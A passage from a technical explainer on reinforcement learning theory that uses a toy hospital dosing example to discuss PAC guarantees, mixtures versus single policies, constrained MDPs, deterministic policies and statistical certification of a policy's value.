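Drawing one policy from the mixture and keeping it adds another source of chance. Even when the average gap is small, a minority of the policies can have large gaps. In the earlier example, the mixture of 100 policies had a gap of only 0.0495, although 5 of them were harmful. The hospital may know the average almost perfectly and still draw one of those 5. Zamir, Boone and colleagues (2026) note in *Closing the Log Gap* that the conversion keeps the original success probability if it outputs the mixture, but that researchers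 more often ask for a single policy.

*A Theoretical Framework for Partially Observed Reward-States in RLHF* states its regret-to-PAC conversion for a single policy drawn at random, with probability at least 1 − 2δ. But the proof treats the drawn policy's gap as equal to the average gap of all the policies, so it establishes the guarantee only for the mixture, not for the single drawn policy.

The lemma as stated is too strong. In one counterexample, there are a million policies with values between 0 and 1, of which 5% have a gap of 0.80 and the rest have a gap of 0.01. If the lemma held with δ = 0.01, the drawn policy's gap would be below about 0.07 with probability at least 98%. The actual probability is 95%, because 5% of draws have a gap of 0.80.

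### Testing several candidates

*Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) describes how to obtain a single policy without the δ² factor. The hospital runs the learning algorithm several times independently and draws one policy from each run. It then tests each policy on new patients and keeps the one with the best average result.

If each draw has at least an even chance of being good, the chance that seven draws all fail is at most

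(½)⁷ = 1/128

or just under 0.8%. Every further candidate halves this probability, so the number of candidates only has to grow like ln(1/δ). The runs need to be independent because seven policies from the same run depend on the same training data, and one unlucky run could make all of them bad.

A bad candidate may test well by luck, so Zamir and colleagues split δ equally between the chance that all candidates are bad and the chance that the test results are misleading. For δ = 0.01, this takes eight candidates. They count a candidate as good if its gap is at most ε/3, and they make the tests large enough to estimate every candidate's value to within ε/3. In the worst case, the estimate is ε/3 too low for the good candidate and ε/3 too high for the winner, so the winner's gap is still at most ε.

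On a scale where total reward runs from 0 to 1, with C = 1 and m candidates, the numbers of patients are

learning, per candidate: 36 / ε²

testing, per candidate: 9 × ln(4m/δ) / (2ε²)

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, each candidate needs 3,600 patients for learning and 3,632 for testing. The table compares this method to a single draw at ε = 0.1.

| δ | Patients with a single draw | Candidates | Learning patients | Test patients | Total with testing |
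|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 5 | 18,000 | 11,900 | 29,900 |
| 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 8 | 28,800 | 29,100 | 57,900 |
| 0.0001 | 10 billion | 15 | 54,000 | 89,800 | 143,800 |

The single draw needs fewer patients when δ is 0.1, but drawing several candidates and testing them needs far fewer when δ is small. As δ shrinks, the tests account for a growing share of the total number of patients, because more candidates must be tested and each test must be longer.

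Test patients also bear some of the loss. For δ = 0.01, about 29,000 of them receive unverified policies, and up to half of the candidates may miss the target of ε/3. The average loss is modest, however, because a candidate's expected gap is at most 1/60. The tests therefore add at most about 480 to the expected regret, and the eight learning runs can add about as much.

Some algorithms avoid both the draw and the tests. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with loglog(T) Switching Cost* (2022) presents one that discards poor policies in stages. With high probability, every policy that remains at the end is near-optimal, so the hospital can use any of them. But its bound on the number of episodes grows like H⁵S²A/ε², while the best bounds grow like H³SA/ε². For a toy hospital with 10 states and 35 decisions per stay, the first expression is 12,250 times the second.

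The most recent progress concerns the logarithmic factors. In the worst case, any algorithm with an output PAC guarantee needs a number of episodes of order

H³SA × ln(1/δ) / ε²

Earlier algorithms exceeded this limit only by extra logarithmic factors. Zamir and colleagues were the first to remove such factors from the main term of the expected regret bound. They used margins of error whose logarithmic part shrinks as the algorithm gains experience with an action. They then applied the method of testing several candidates to obtain the first output PAC bound that matches the limit, up to a constant, for some values of ε and δ.

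If the toy hospital has 5 possible doses, the bound applies only when ε is at most about 0.0014 periods out of 35. With δ = 0.01, the bound is then about 6 trillion patients, even ignoring constant factors. For larger ε, Zamir and colleagues acknowledge that converting the regret bound of an older algorithm, MVP, can give better results. Their theorem answers a long-standing question about what is possible in principle, but it does not make a certified policy practical for a hospital.

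### A guarantee at every tolerance

An algorithm can satisfy a bound on its number of mistakes at one tolerance ε and still stop improving once its gap from optimal is just below ε. Dann and colleagues' uniform-PAC guarantee prevents this by bounding the number of mistakes for every ε at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, gaps above any given ε > 0 eventually stop occurring, so the policies converge to an optimal one.

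Low regret follows from the integral at the start. Suppose the number of gaps above ε is at most C/ε² for every ε, where C again depends on the size of the problem. The count also cannot exceed the number of patients, T, so

R(T) ≤ ∫ min(T, C/ε²) dε ≤ 2√(CT)

With C = 1 and a million patients, the regret is at most 2,000. Applying the same mistake bound at a single, well-chosen tolerance gave an upper limit of 20,000.

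This guarantee requires an algorithm to keep learning forever, with margins of error that stay valid forever. By the *law of the iterated logarithm*, the error of the average of n observations keeps returning to about √(2 ln ln n / n) standard deviations as n grows, so a margin that shrinks faster will eventually fail. A margin of √(ln T / n) stays valid but is too wide, because it grows with T even while the algorithm isn't trying an action.

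Dann and colleagues' algorithm, UBEV, uses a margin close to the narrowest possible rate:

φ = √( (2 ln ln n + ln(18SAH/δ)) / n )

Here n is the number of times the algorithm has taken this action in this state at this point in the episode. In the toy hospital, with δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.131 after 1,000 observations and 0.0135 after 100,000. It shrinks almost tenfold with a hundred times the data, so the iterated logarithm slows the decrease very little.

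UBEV adds φ to the estimated immediate reward, and φ times the number of remaining decisions to the estimated value of what follows. It then takes the action with the highest total. Because φ does not depend on the total number of patients, the margin added for a dose stays the same while the dose is unused. Once that dose's total is far enough below the highest, the algorithm does not return to it unless the estimates for the other doses drop.

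In Dann and colleagues' simulations with 5, 50 and 200 states, UBEV learned significantly faster than a version of UCBVI that differed mainly in its margins. For small ε, the proven bound on UBEV's number of mistakes is within a factor of H of the theoretical minimum, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Uniform-PAC is not the best standard for every use, although Dann and colleagues call it the new "gold-standard" for reinforcement learning. A uniform-PAC algorithm makes a finite number of mistakes, so their theorem about two treatments applies to it, and on at least one problem its expected regret does not grow more slowly than T. With probability up to δ, it may permanently stop trying the best dose. A hospital has to choose between an algorithm that never stops trying inferior doses and one that stops but may, with small probability, have excluded the best dose.

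UBEV also needs a separate estimate for every state, which is impossible when there are too many states to visit. *Frozen Policy Iteration* (2026) proves a uniform-PAC bound for problems in which the value of each action is a linear function of d features. The bound on the number of mistakes grows like d²H⁶/ε² and does not depend on the number of states. However, it counts only gaps larger than ε plus a fixed allowance, and it assumes that the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state, which is not true of patients.

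### Certificates and stopping rules

A uniform-PAC bound might allow at most 500 patients with a gap above 1, but it does not identify them. In 2018, Dann, Li and colleagues proposed policy certificates, which address this by bounding each policy's gap before the hospital uses it.

Such a certificate can come from two calculations. Adding margins of error at every decision gives an upper limit on the best possible value, and subtracting them gives a lower limit on the current policy's value. If the limits are 30.4 and 28.9 periods, the policy's gap is at most 1.5 periods. With probability at least 1 − δ, the limits hold for every episode at once, so the hospital can check the certificate as often as it likes.

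The same idea can tell a hospital when to stop learning. Kaufmann and colleagues present an algorithm, BPI-UCRL, that calculates an upper and a lower limit on the best possible value after every episode. It stops when they differ by at most ε, and it returns the policy that looks best according to the lower limits. If the limits are valid, then

V(returned policy) ≥ lower limit ≥ upper limit − ε ≥ V(best) − ε

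This is an output PAC guarantee for a single policy, without a random draw or a separate round of tests.

The proof that the algorithm stops resembles a regret proof. As long as it continues, the difference between the limits exceeds ε in every episode, so after T episodes the differences add up to more than εT. But their sum can grow only like C√T, if slowly growing terms are ignored. Together these give

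εT < C√T, so T < C²/ε²

Here δ affects C only through a logarithm. The conversion by random draw needs the δ² because the hospital knows that most past policies are good but doesn't know which ones are. A stopping rule based on certified limits identifies a good policy directly.

In the toy hospital, with ε = 1 period and δ = 0.05, Kaufmann and colleagues' worst-case bound on the stopping time still exceeds 300 billion patients. The algorithm may stop much earlier because its limits depend on the data it collects, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

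### When a low average misleads

Tirinzoni, Al-Marjani and Kaufmann (2022) prove in *Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning* that it can be a serious mistake for a learner to stop once its average regret is low.

A learner can treat patients well before it can certify that its policy is near-optimal. In a hospital where nearly all doses are equally good, almost any learner does well from the beginning, so its average regret is tiny. But its early data can't rule out that a dose it has hardly tried is better than the rest by more than ε. Ruling this out takes roughly 1/ε² patients per dose in each state.

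Tirinzoni and colleagues construct a problem of this type with many optimal actions. A low-regret algorithm brings its average expected regret below εδ, the level that the conversion by random draw requires, after a number of episodes that grows only with the logarithm of S and A. Yet any algorithm with an output PAC guarantee must continue, on average, for at least

SA × ln(1/(4δ)) / (16ε²)

episodes. Take ε = 0.1, δ = 0.01, 10 million states, 10 actions and 25 decisions per episode. Average regret is low enough after at most 20 million episodes, but a learner with the guarantee needs at least 2 billion.

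The conversion remains valid if the hospital can calculate in advance when to stop. A worst-case regret bound lets it do this, because the bound depends only on known quantities such as S, A and H. Many recent regret bounds are lower because they depend on how easy the particular problem is. A hospital that is still learning does not know this, so it cannot use such a bound to choose a stopping time. Papers that convert these bounds into numbers of episodes may therefore report fewer episodes than any algorithm with the guarantee needs.

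Low regret can also slow the search for a good policy. *Beyond No Regret* describes a problem where any low-regret learner followed by a conversion needs at least about S × ln(1/δ)/ε episodes. On the same problem, an algorithm built to find a good policy needs a number of episodes that does not increase as ε shrinks, so its advantage can be arbitrarily large. Tirinzoni and colleagues explain that a low-regret learner concentrates on policies with high rewards, which may rarely reach the states it still needs to learn about. For instance, a dosing program that keeps nearly everybody stable will collect little data on how to treat unstable patients.

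Two papers from 2026 develop stopping rules for finding a policy. In one of them, *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes*, Kone and Jamieson draw random models of the environment that are plausible given the data, looking for one that contradicts the current guess at the best policy. They stop when finding one takes more than a set number of draws. Their lower bound implies that the effort should depend on whichever near-optimal policy is easiest to verify, so a hospital with many good policies does not have to find out which is best.

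*Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* (2026) extends the PAC guarantee from a policy's average total reward to its *entropic value*, which weights total rewards exponentially and can give very bad outcomes more influence than an average does. The paper's stopping rule guarantees that the returned policy's entropic value is within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − δ. This partly answers the objection that patients do not experience averages, but the bound on the number of episodes grows exponentially with the strength of the weighting.

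## Whether a single policy can replace a mixture, and at what cost

Testing several policies from a mixture and keeping the best one works only if the mixture contains a good policy, and it may not when there is a limit on average cost. In the two-drug example, where average toxicity must not exceed 0.3, a learning algorithm may alternate between giving everybody the strong drug, which breaks the limit, and giving everybody the mild one, which gives up much of the benefit. Only the mixture is close to optimal, so a hospital that wants a single policy has to find one outside the mixture.

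### Why the policies oscillate

Most algorithms for constrained MDPs are *primal-dual methods*, which replace the limit with an adjustable penalty λ on each unit of cost. They repeat two steps. First they improve the policy's score, which is its reward minus the penalty. Then they raise λ if the policy's cost is above the limit and lower it if the cost is below. If p is the probability of giving the strong drug, the score in the two-drug example is

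1 + 2p − λ(p − 0.3)

The best choice is p = 1 when λ is below 2 and p = 0 when λ is above 2. When λ is exactly 2, every p scores the same. So no value of λ makes the right answer, p = 0.3, the only best choice.

Suppose the algorithm switches to the best policy in each round and then changes λ by the amount that toxicity differs from 0.3. The strong drug raises λ by 0.7, and the mild drug lowers it by 0.3. Starting from 1.75, λ goes through

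1.75, 2.45, 2.15, 1.85, 2.55, 2.25, 1.95, 2.65, 2.35, 2.05

and then returns to 1.75. The algorithm chooses the strong drug in rounds 1, 4 and 7 and the mild drug in the other seven. Average toxicity is 0.3 and average benefit is 1.6, which is optimal, although three of the ten policies have a toxicity of 1.

The average comes out right because λ keeps a running total of the excess toxicity. After T rounds,

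average toxicity − 0.3 = (final λ − initial λ) / T

The right-hand side shrinks to zero as long as λ stays within a fixed range. The equation does not bound the toxicity of any particular policy.

Practical algorithms still oscillate, even though they change the policy gradually. When λ passes 2, p begins to fall, but λ keeps rising while p is above 0.3. By the time p reaches 0.3, the penalty is far too high and pushes p well below 0.3. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows a standard primal-dual method oscillating this way on a constrained problem with only two actions.

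The proofs for these methods usually cover only the mixture of all the policies. To use it, the hospital has to store every policy, and the limit holds only on average over the random draw. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), practitioners therefore tend to deploy the final policy without the guarantee. In the example, the final policy would give every patient the strong drug if the method stopped after round 7, and the mild one if it stopped after round 8.

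### Merging the mixture into one policy

The hospital can combine the policies by averaging how often each of them takes each action. Let μ(s, a) be the expected number of times per patient that a policy reaches state s and takes action a there, with each decision in the stay counted separately. The policy's value is the sum of μ(s, a) × r(s, a) over all states and actions, where r is the reward, and its expected cost is a sum of the same form. Averaging the frequencies of several policies therefore averages their values and costs too. If μ̄ is the average over the mixture, the merged policy takes action a in state s with probability

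π(a | s) = μ̄(s, a) / Σ μ̄(s, b)

where the sum runs over all actions b. This single policy has the same value and the same expected cost as the mixture.

It would be simpler to average the policies' action probabilities, but that can break the limit. Suppose all patients arrive in the same state, and the hospital uses policies A and B half the time each. Under A, 10 patients in 100 later become unstable, and all 10 get the strong drug. Under B, 40 in 100 become unstable, and all 40 get the mild drug. The mixture gives the strong drug to 5 patients in 100 on average. The merged policy chooses between the two starting doses with equal probability, so 25 patients in 100 become unstable. It gives an unstable patient the strong drug with probability

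10 / (10 + 40) = 0.2

which again makes 5 in 100. Averaging the action probabilities would give an unstable patient the strong drug with probability 0.5, or 12.5 in 100. If the limit is 10 in 100, the merged policy meets it and the simple average does not.

Calculating the frequencies exactly requires a model of how patients respond. For every state s′,

visits to s′ = patients who start in s′ + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × μ(s, a)

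where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving from s to s′ after action a. The hospital has to know these probabilities and the mix of patients at admission. But if it knew both, it could find the best frequencies directly by linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a sum under limits, and would not need a mixture at all.

Merging is more useful when the hospital has only records of patients treated under the mixture. The formula is then the share of visits to state s in which patients got action a, which the hospital can estimate by counting. The estimate is poor in states that few patients reach, and counting is impossible if the state includes measurements so precise that no two patients match. Another drawback is that some patients in the records were treated under policies that broke the limit.

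### Damping the oscillation

Researchers have also modified the primal-dual method to make its policies converge, so that a guarantee can be proved for the last one (a last-iterate guarantee). Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* that safety-critical applications need this because deployment uses a single policy, so the limit should hold for that policy and not only for an average.

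Their method uses *regularization*, which here means two small extra terms in the objective. One rewards the policy for being random, and the other pulls the penalty towards zero. For the two drugs, each step works as follows:

1. Compute a weight for the strong drug, p × exp(η(3 − λ − τ ln p)).
2. Compute a weight for the mild drug, (1 − p) × exp(η(1 − τ ln(1 − p))).
3. Set the new p to the strong drug's share of the two weights.
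4. Set the new λ to (1 − ητ)λ + η(p − 0.3), using the old p and never going below zero.

Here η is the step size and τ is the regularization strength. The term −τ ln p is a bonus that grows as the strong drug becomes rare, which keeps p away from 0. The matching term for the mild drug keeps p away from 1. The factor (1 − ητ) shrinks the penalty slightly at every step.

With p = 0.5, λ = 3, η = 0.05 and τ = 0.01, the weights are about 0.500 and 0.526, so p falls to 0.4875. The penalty rises to 2.9985 + 0.01 = 3.0085, even though it was already above 2, because toxicity is still above the limit. The algorithm will still overshoot, but if the steps are small enough, each swing is smaller than the one before. With τ = 0, a similar calculation near the balance point gives swings that grow, however small the steps are.

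With damping, the process no longer settles at p = 0.3, because some excess toxicity has to balance the shrinking of λ. At rest, this excess equals τλ, or about 2τ here. The table gives results for three values of τ, using the step size that damps the swings fastest near the resting point.

| τ | Average toxicity at rest | Excess over the limit | Steps for the swings to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 35 |
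| 0.01 | 0.320 | 0.020 | about 3,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.302 | 0.002 | about 290,000 |

Each tenfold reduction in the excess takes about a hundred times as many steps, even in a problem with one state and no uncertainty about the drugs. The hospital can remove the excess by setting a stricter limit. With τ = 0.01 and a limit of 0.27, average toxicity settles at about 0.29.

Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, build such a margin into the learning process. They are concerned with harm that does not average out, as in automated anaesthesia, where a few severe breaches of a threshold may do irreversible damage. Their algorithm starts with a wide safety margin and narrows it as data accumulate. The total violation, in which episodes below the limit do not offset those above it, stays nearly constant as the number of episodes T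 grows, and the last policy also has a guarantee. Two earlier last-iterate methods allow this total to grow like T^0.93 and T^(6/7).

Using a single policy instead of a mixture sacrifices reward. The regret bound for Zuo and colleagues' algorithm, again without cancellation, grows like T^(5/6), while some methods that guarantee only the average policy achieve √T. For a million episodes, leaving out constants, these bounds are 100,000 and 1,000. "Violation" also still refers to a policy's expected cost, so a policy with no violation can exceed the threshold for an individual patient.

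Lu and colleagues' October 2026 paper on dual descent reduces the back-and-forth between the policy and the penalty by changing the policy quickly and the penalty slowly. After each small change in the penalty, the algorithm updates the policy starting from the previous one, so the policy stays close to the best one for the current penalty. Earlier versions of this approach had to solve a decision problem almost exactly before every change in the penalty. Lu and colleagues prove that one policy update per penalty change is enough, provided that the first policy is accurate and the penalty changes slowly.

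Their May 2026 paper penalizes the square of the violation. With a weight of 5 on the squared term, the best policy for the two drugs under penalty λ is

p = 0.3 + (2 − λ)/10

Each λ near 2 now has one best p, so the policy no longer jumps between extremes. Under the paper's rule for changing the penalty, λ goes from 0 to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, and toxicity goes from 0.5 to 0.4, 0.35 and 0.325. Toxicity approaches 0.3 without overshooting, leaving no excess in the end. However, every round requires a nearly optimal solution to a new problem, which is easy with two drugs but hard in a full MDP. In Lu and colleagues' tests on simulated robots, their method performed about as well as two strong, heavily engineered alternatives.

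### How much a last-iterate guarantee costs

The published rates give the order of growth in the work an algorithm needs to bring its last policy within ε of both the best value and the limit. They omit constants and, in most cases, logarithmic factors.

| Work | Order of growth | What it counts | Increase when ε is ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, October 2026 | ε^−3.5 | Policy-gradient evaluations | About 3,200 times |
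| Lu and colleagues, May 2026 | ε^−6 | Policy-gradient evaluations | 1 million times |
| Mondal and Aggarwal | ε^−4 | Simulated samples | 10,000 times |
| Tran and colleagues | ε^−6 | Episodes | 1 million times |
| *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* | ε^−14 | Episodes | 100 trillion times |

Rates counted in policy-gradient evaluations are not comparable with rates counted in episodes. A policy-gradient evaluation calculates how changing the policy would change its value and cost. The main theorems in both papers by Lu and colleagues treat this calculation as exact, which in practice requires a known model or a great deal of data. An episode is one patient, so ε^−3.5 evaluations may well require more patients than ε^−6 episodes. For instance, if each evaluation took 1/ε² patients, ε^−3.5 evaluations would take ε^−5.5 patients, and the proof may require more accurate evaluations,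 which would take even more.

Within the same unit, the progress is real. Most earlier last-iterate proofs for the setting that Lu and colleagues study assumed that an episode could begin in any state. In a hospital, that would mean some patients are admitted in every condition the program distinguishes, including ones that normally arise only during treatment. The October paper drops this assumption. It also lets the user choose the number K of policy updates between changes in the penalty, and the rate is then

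ε^−(2 + 3/2^K)

With one update, the exponent is 3.5. With two it is 2.75, with three it is 2.375, and it approaches 2 as K grows.

Tran and colleagues improve on ε^−14 largely by choosing a better ceiling for the penalty. In the older proof, the ceiling rose as ε shrank, and τ had to be of order ε² to compensate. Tran and colleagues fix the ceiling just high enough that the penalty never reaches it. The excess over the limit is then proportional to τ, as in the two-drug calculation, so a τ of order ε is small enough. This larger τ means stronger regularization, which allows larger steps and faster damping.

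The paper's experiment supports the mechanism. Over 30 repetitions of 15,000 policy updates on a small artificial problem, the method fluctuated much less with regularization than without it. The theorem, however, is far from practical. When rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features, the bound on the number of episodes contains the number of decisions per episode to the sixteenth power, even if the policy can represent every update exactly. For a hospital stay with 35 decisions, that factor alone is about 5 × 10²⁴.

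*Last-Iterate Convergence of General Parameterized Policies in Constrained MDPs* (Mondal and Aggarwal, 2024) allows a more direct estimate of how many more samples a single policy requires. Its method works for policies represented by neural networks and needs ε^−4 samples. Mondal and Aggarwal's earlier method, which guarantees only the average over its policies, needs ε^−2, the fewest possible for any algorithm. With ε = 0.01, that is 100 million samples against 10,000, leaving out constants. To collect these samples, the newer method also returns to the same state and tries every action from it, which is possible in a simulator but not with a patient.

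Some of the extra work of finding a single policy may come from the current proofs and algorithms, since there is no proof that a single stochastic policy must take more work to find than a mixture. When Lu and colleagues solve each intermediate problem accurately, their last policy has a rate of ε^−2 evaluations, which is also typical of methods that guarantee only a mixture.

### The coin flips that remain

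Merging and damping both produce a single fixed policy, which the hospital can store, test and use unchanged. This addresses the objection that a policy drawn from a mixture may badly violate the limit, but identical patients can still be treated differently. In the two-drug example, the merged and damped policies each give the strong drug to about 30% of patients, chosen at random.

Regularization even makes the policy randomize in more states. With one limit on a long-run average, an optimal policy needs to randomize in at most one state, but a regularized policy gives every action some probability in every state. At the regularized optimum, an action's probability is proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is the expected total that follows the action, after penalties and including the bonus for randomness. Suppose τ is 0.01 and there are two doses. If one dose's Q is lower by 0.02, about 12%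 of the patients in that state get that dose. If it is lower by 0.1, about 5 in 100,000 do.

The hospital could set the smallest probabilities to zero, but it would have to check again that the policy stays within the limit, because patients would reach different states. It would still have to randomize wherever the limit makes randomizing worthwhile. A hospital that rules out randomized treatment has to look for a deterministic policy from the start.

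### Requiring a deterministic policy

Finding the best deterministic policy under a limit is like packing a bag with items that cannot be cut. Suppose 20% of patients are of type A and would gain 2.2 from switching to the strong drug. Types B and C each make up 15% of patients and would gain 2. The rest would gain nothing. The strong drug again has a toxicity of 1, and the limit is 0.3.

| Rule | Average toxicity | Average gain |
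|---|---|---|
| Strong drug for A only | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Strong drug for B and C | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Strong drug for all of A and, by lottery, two-thirds of B | 0.30 | 0.64 |

The best randomized policy starts with the patients who gain most and uses a lottery to fill the remaining space. A deterministic policy that starts with the same patients stops at 0.44, because neither B nor C fits in the remaining space. The best deterministic policy leaves out the patients who gain most. To find it, a program may have to compare many combinations, and with 30 types of patient there are more than a billion.

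In *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, Jeremy McMahan summarizes how widespread this difficulty is. Finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard for four common kinds of limit:

- on the expected cost
- on the probability that the cost exceeds a budget
- on the total cost in every possible run
- on the running total at every moment of every possible run

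It is NP-hard even to find a deterministic policy that satisfies a limit on the probability, or two of the other limits together.

McMahan's algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy for any one of the other three limits. It reverses the problem and looks for the cheapest policy that reaches a required value. The program carries this requirement from decision to decision. Suppose the policy still has to achieve 20 periods in range, and a dose yields 1 now and leaves the patient stable or unstable with equal probability. The requirements for the two possible next states must then average at least 19. They could be 24 if the patient is stable and 14 if not, since

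1 + ½ × 24 + ½ × 14 = 20

The algorithm works backwards from the last decision, choosing the dose and the later requirements with the lowest cost. It can't check every possible requirement, so it rounds them to a grid. The resulting policy stays within the budget, and its value is within ε of the best that any deterministic policy can achieve.

The number of calculations is at most of order

H⁷S⁵A / ε³

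for H decisions, S states and A actions, when each reward is at most 1. This is polynomial, so it avoids the explosion in the number of combinations, but it is still large. A toy hospital with 35 decisions, 10 states and 5 doses, and with ε equal to 1 period, needs about 3 × 10¹⁶ calculations. A computer that does a billion per second would take about a year. McMahan describes a faster version, but every version needs a known model.

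The policy is also deterministic in a weaker sense than a patient might expect. It always takes the same action for a given state and requirement, but the requirement depends on what happened earlier. Two patients with identical readings today may therefore get different doses because their earlier readings differed. The doses are not chosen at random, but the doctor would have to explain the difference by citing the requirement, a number that exists only to keep the policy within its budget.

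How much value a deterministic policy loses depends on the problem. It loses none when a limit must hold in every possible run, because randomizing does not help there. For limits on expected cost, Helmeczi and colleagues measured the loss in six test problems where the decision-maker cannot observe the true state. In one, a robot crosses a maze, and in another, it looks for valuable rocks with an unreliable sensor and a limited budget for checking them. For each problem, they compared the best randomized and deterministic policies they could compute, using 100 starting points and three budgets.

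When the number of decisions was fixed, the deterministic policy lost very little compared with the randomized one in four of the six problems. The exceptions were the maze and rock problems, where the constraint may prevent a deterministic policy from taking a route or making a check that it needs. But for at least 80% of starting points in the rock problem, the deterministic policy was within 1% of the randomized one.

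Losses were often substantial in versions with no fixed end. Helmeczi and colleagues attribute this to the policy having to do the same thing every time it has the same information. When the number of decisions is fixed, by contrast, a policy can inspect at some steps and not at others, which spreads the cost much as randomizing would. A hospital stay of 35 decisions is closer to the fixed-length case, which is encouraging for hospitals that want to avoid randomizing.

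These figures come from approximate models. In simulations, some of the randomized policies exceeded their budgets, in one case by 28%, so small differences in the calculated values may not hold in practice. The search for a deterministic policy could also be slow. With 20 decisions and a limit of 1,000 seconds per calculation, it ran out of time in 23 of 100 cases on one problem and 13 of 100 on another.

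### Replacing the coin with a fixed rule

One can also start from a good stochastic policy and replace its random choices with a deterministic rule. Researchers have studied this for classifiers, which make a single yes-or-no decision about each person. A stochastic classifier outputs yes for a person with features x with probability f(x). *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (Wu, Chen and Liu, 2022) compares ways to turn it into a deterministic classifier that outputs yes about equally often.

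One method, which Cotter, Gupta and Narasimhan proposed, uses a *hash function*, a formula that scrambles a person's details into a number that looks random. The classifier says yes if f(x) is at least as large as this number, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose f(x) is 0.3 for every patient, and yes means the strong drug. Like the rule based on the last digit of a blood test, the classifier gives it to about 30% of patients and treats identical patients alike. But two patients who differ slightly have unrelated numbers, so they get different drugs with probability

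2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42

exactly as if the hospital had flipped a coin for each. Wu and colleagues prove that this method can be almost as unfair to similar people as a completely random rule, however fair the original classifier was.

They also consider drawing one threshold at random and using it for everybody. Two patients with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.32 then get different drugs only if the threshold falls between those values, a 2% chance. This preserves the fairness of the original classifier, but the share of patients who get the strong drug can be far from the intended one. If every patient has a probability of 0.3, there is a 30% chance that all of them get it. With hashing and 1,000 equally common sets of patient details, the share would typically be within one or two percentage points of 30%.

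As a compromise, Wu and colleagues' own method uses a hash function that usually gives similar patients the same number and dissimilar patients different ones. Similar patients then tend to share a threshold, while the differences in thresholds between groups keep the total close to its target. The hospital must first decide which patients count as similar, and the method works only for certain measures of similarity.

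Wu and colleagues prove that no method can completely remove unfairness between very similar people when the deterministic classifier comes from a finite set of rules that are not all trivial. Any rule that treats people differently has a boundary, and two people on either side of it may be almost identical. Someone who objects to coin flips because similar patients get different drugs should therefore have some objection to deterministic cut-offs too, although a cut-off at least lets the doctor point to a difference between the patients.

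The comparison with treatment policies is imperfect because a classifier decides only once. If a patient returns to the same state, a stochastic policy draws a new dose, but a hashed policy repeats the old one. The repetition changes how long patients stay in each state, so the hospital would have to recalculate the policy's value and cost. Including the day in the hashed patient details would avoid the repetition, but the choice of dose would then look even more arbitrary.

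### Deterministic policies during learning

Banning randomization can also slow learning, even if the final policy is deterministic. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, study settings where data are easy to collect but the policy is hard to change. For example, a new treatment policy may need lengthy safety checks before use but can then gather data from many patients quickly. They ask how many policies a learner must deploy, one after another, before it can return a policy with an output PAC guarantee.

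Huang and colleagues assume that d features of each state and action determine the rewards and transitions. In the worst case, a learner that may deploy only deterministic policies needs on the order of d × H deployments, where H is the number of decisions per episode. If the learner may deploy any policy, including a mixture, it needs about H, apart from a logarithmic factor. They give algorithms that essentially match both figures.

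Learning with deterministic policies can take more deployments because there can be about d × H separate things to learn, and one deterministic policy can explore only a few of them. A mixture gives different policies to different patients, so a single deployment can explore many of those things. With 20 features (d) and 35 decisions (H), and leaving out constants, learning takes 700 deployments with deterministic policies and 35 with mixtures. If each deployment needed three months of checks, learning would take 175 years with deterministic policies and about 9 with mixtures.

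Mixtures cannot remove the dependence on H. Huang and colleagues give the example of staged treatment, where patients may refuse to continue if an early stage does not work. The hospital then cannot collect enough data on later stages until it has found a good policy for the earlier ones.

These are worst-case results, and many real problems will need fewer deployments. The number of patients per deployment must also stay within a polynomial bound, and for the algorithm that uses mixtures, this number grows if some states are hard to reach under every policy. A hospital could get much of the same benefit without randomizing by using a different deterministic policy on each ward, but similar patients on different wards would still get different treatment.

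## Whether the available data can support a high-confidence certificate

A hospital that has settled on one policy, deterministic or stochastic, still needs evidence that the policy works. PAC theorems require enormous numbers of patients because they cover every possible problem and compare the policy with the best possible one. A certificate for one policy can instead show only that the policy's value exceeds some level, such as the value of current practice, using a procedure that errs with probability at most δ. The hospital can gather the evidence by treating new patients under the policy or use records of patients it treated under an older one.

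### Testing on new patients

Suppose each patient's result is the share of periods in range, so it lies between 0 and 1. The hospital treats n new patients, averages their results and subtracts a margin. *Hoeffding's inequality*, a standard bound for averages of independent results, gives a sufficient margin:

√( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's value is no lower than the average minus this margin. For δ = 0.05 and a margin of 0.05,

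n = ln 20 / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 600

If 600 patients average 0.80, the hospital can certify a value of at least 0.75. Reducing the margin from 0.05 to 0.01 takes 25 times as many patients, about 15,000. These sample sizes don't depend on how many states or doses the program distinguishes. But the hospital has to fix the policy before the test, and the test patients have to be a random sample of the kind of patient it will treat later.

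The hospital can bound the rate of rare failures by counting cases. If a policy's true failure rate were 1%, the probability of no failures in 299 cases would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. If the hospital sees no failures in 299 cases, it can therefore certify a failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence.

| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed with no failures | Cases needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
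| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

A good policy can easily fail to meet this standard. If its true failure rate is 0.5%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 cases without a failure. Testing also exposes patients to an uncertified policy, which is the main reason to look at old records first.

### Reweighting old records

The weighting method for a single choice between two drugs extends to a series of decisions. For each patient in the records, the hospital calculates a weight:

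weight = product over all decisions of (probability of the recorded dose under the new policy ÷ its probability under the old policy)

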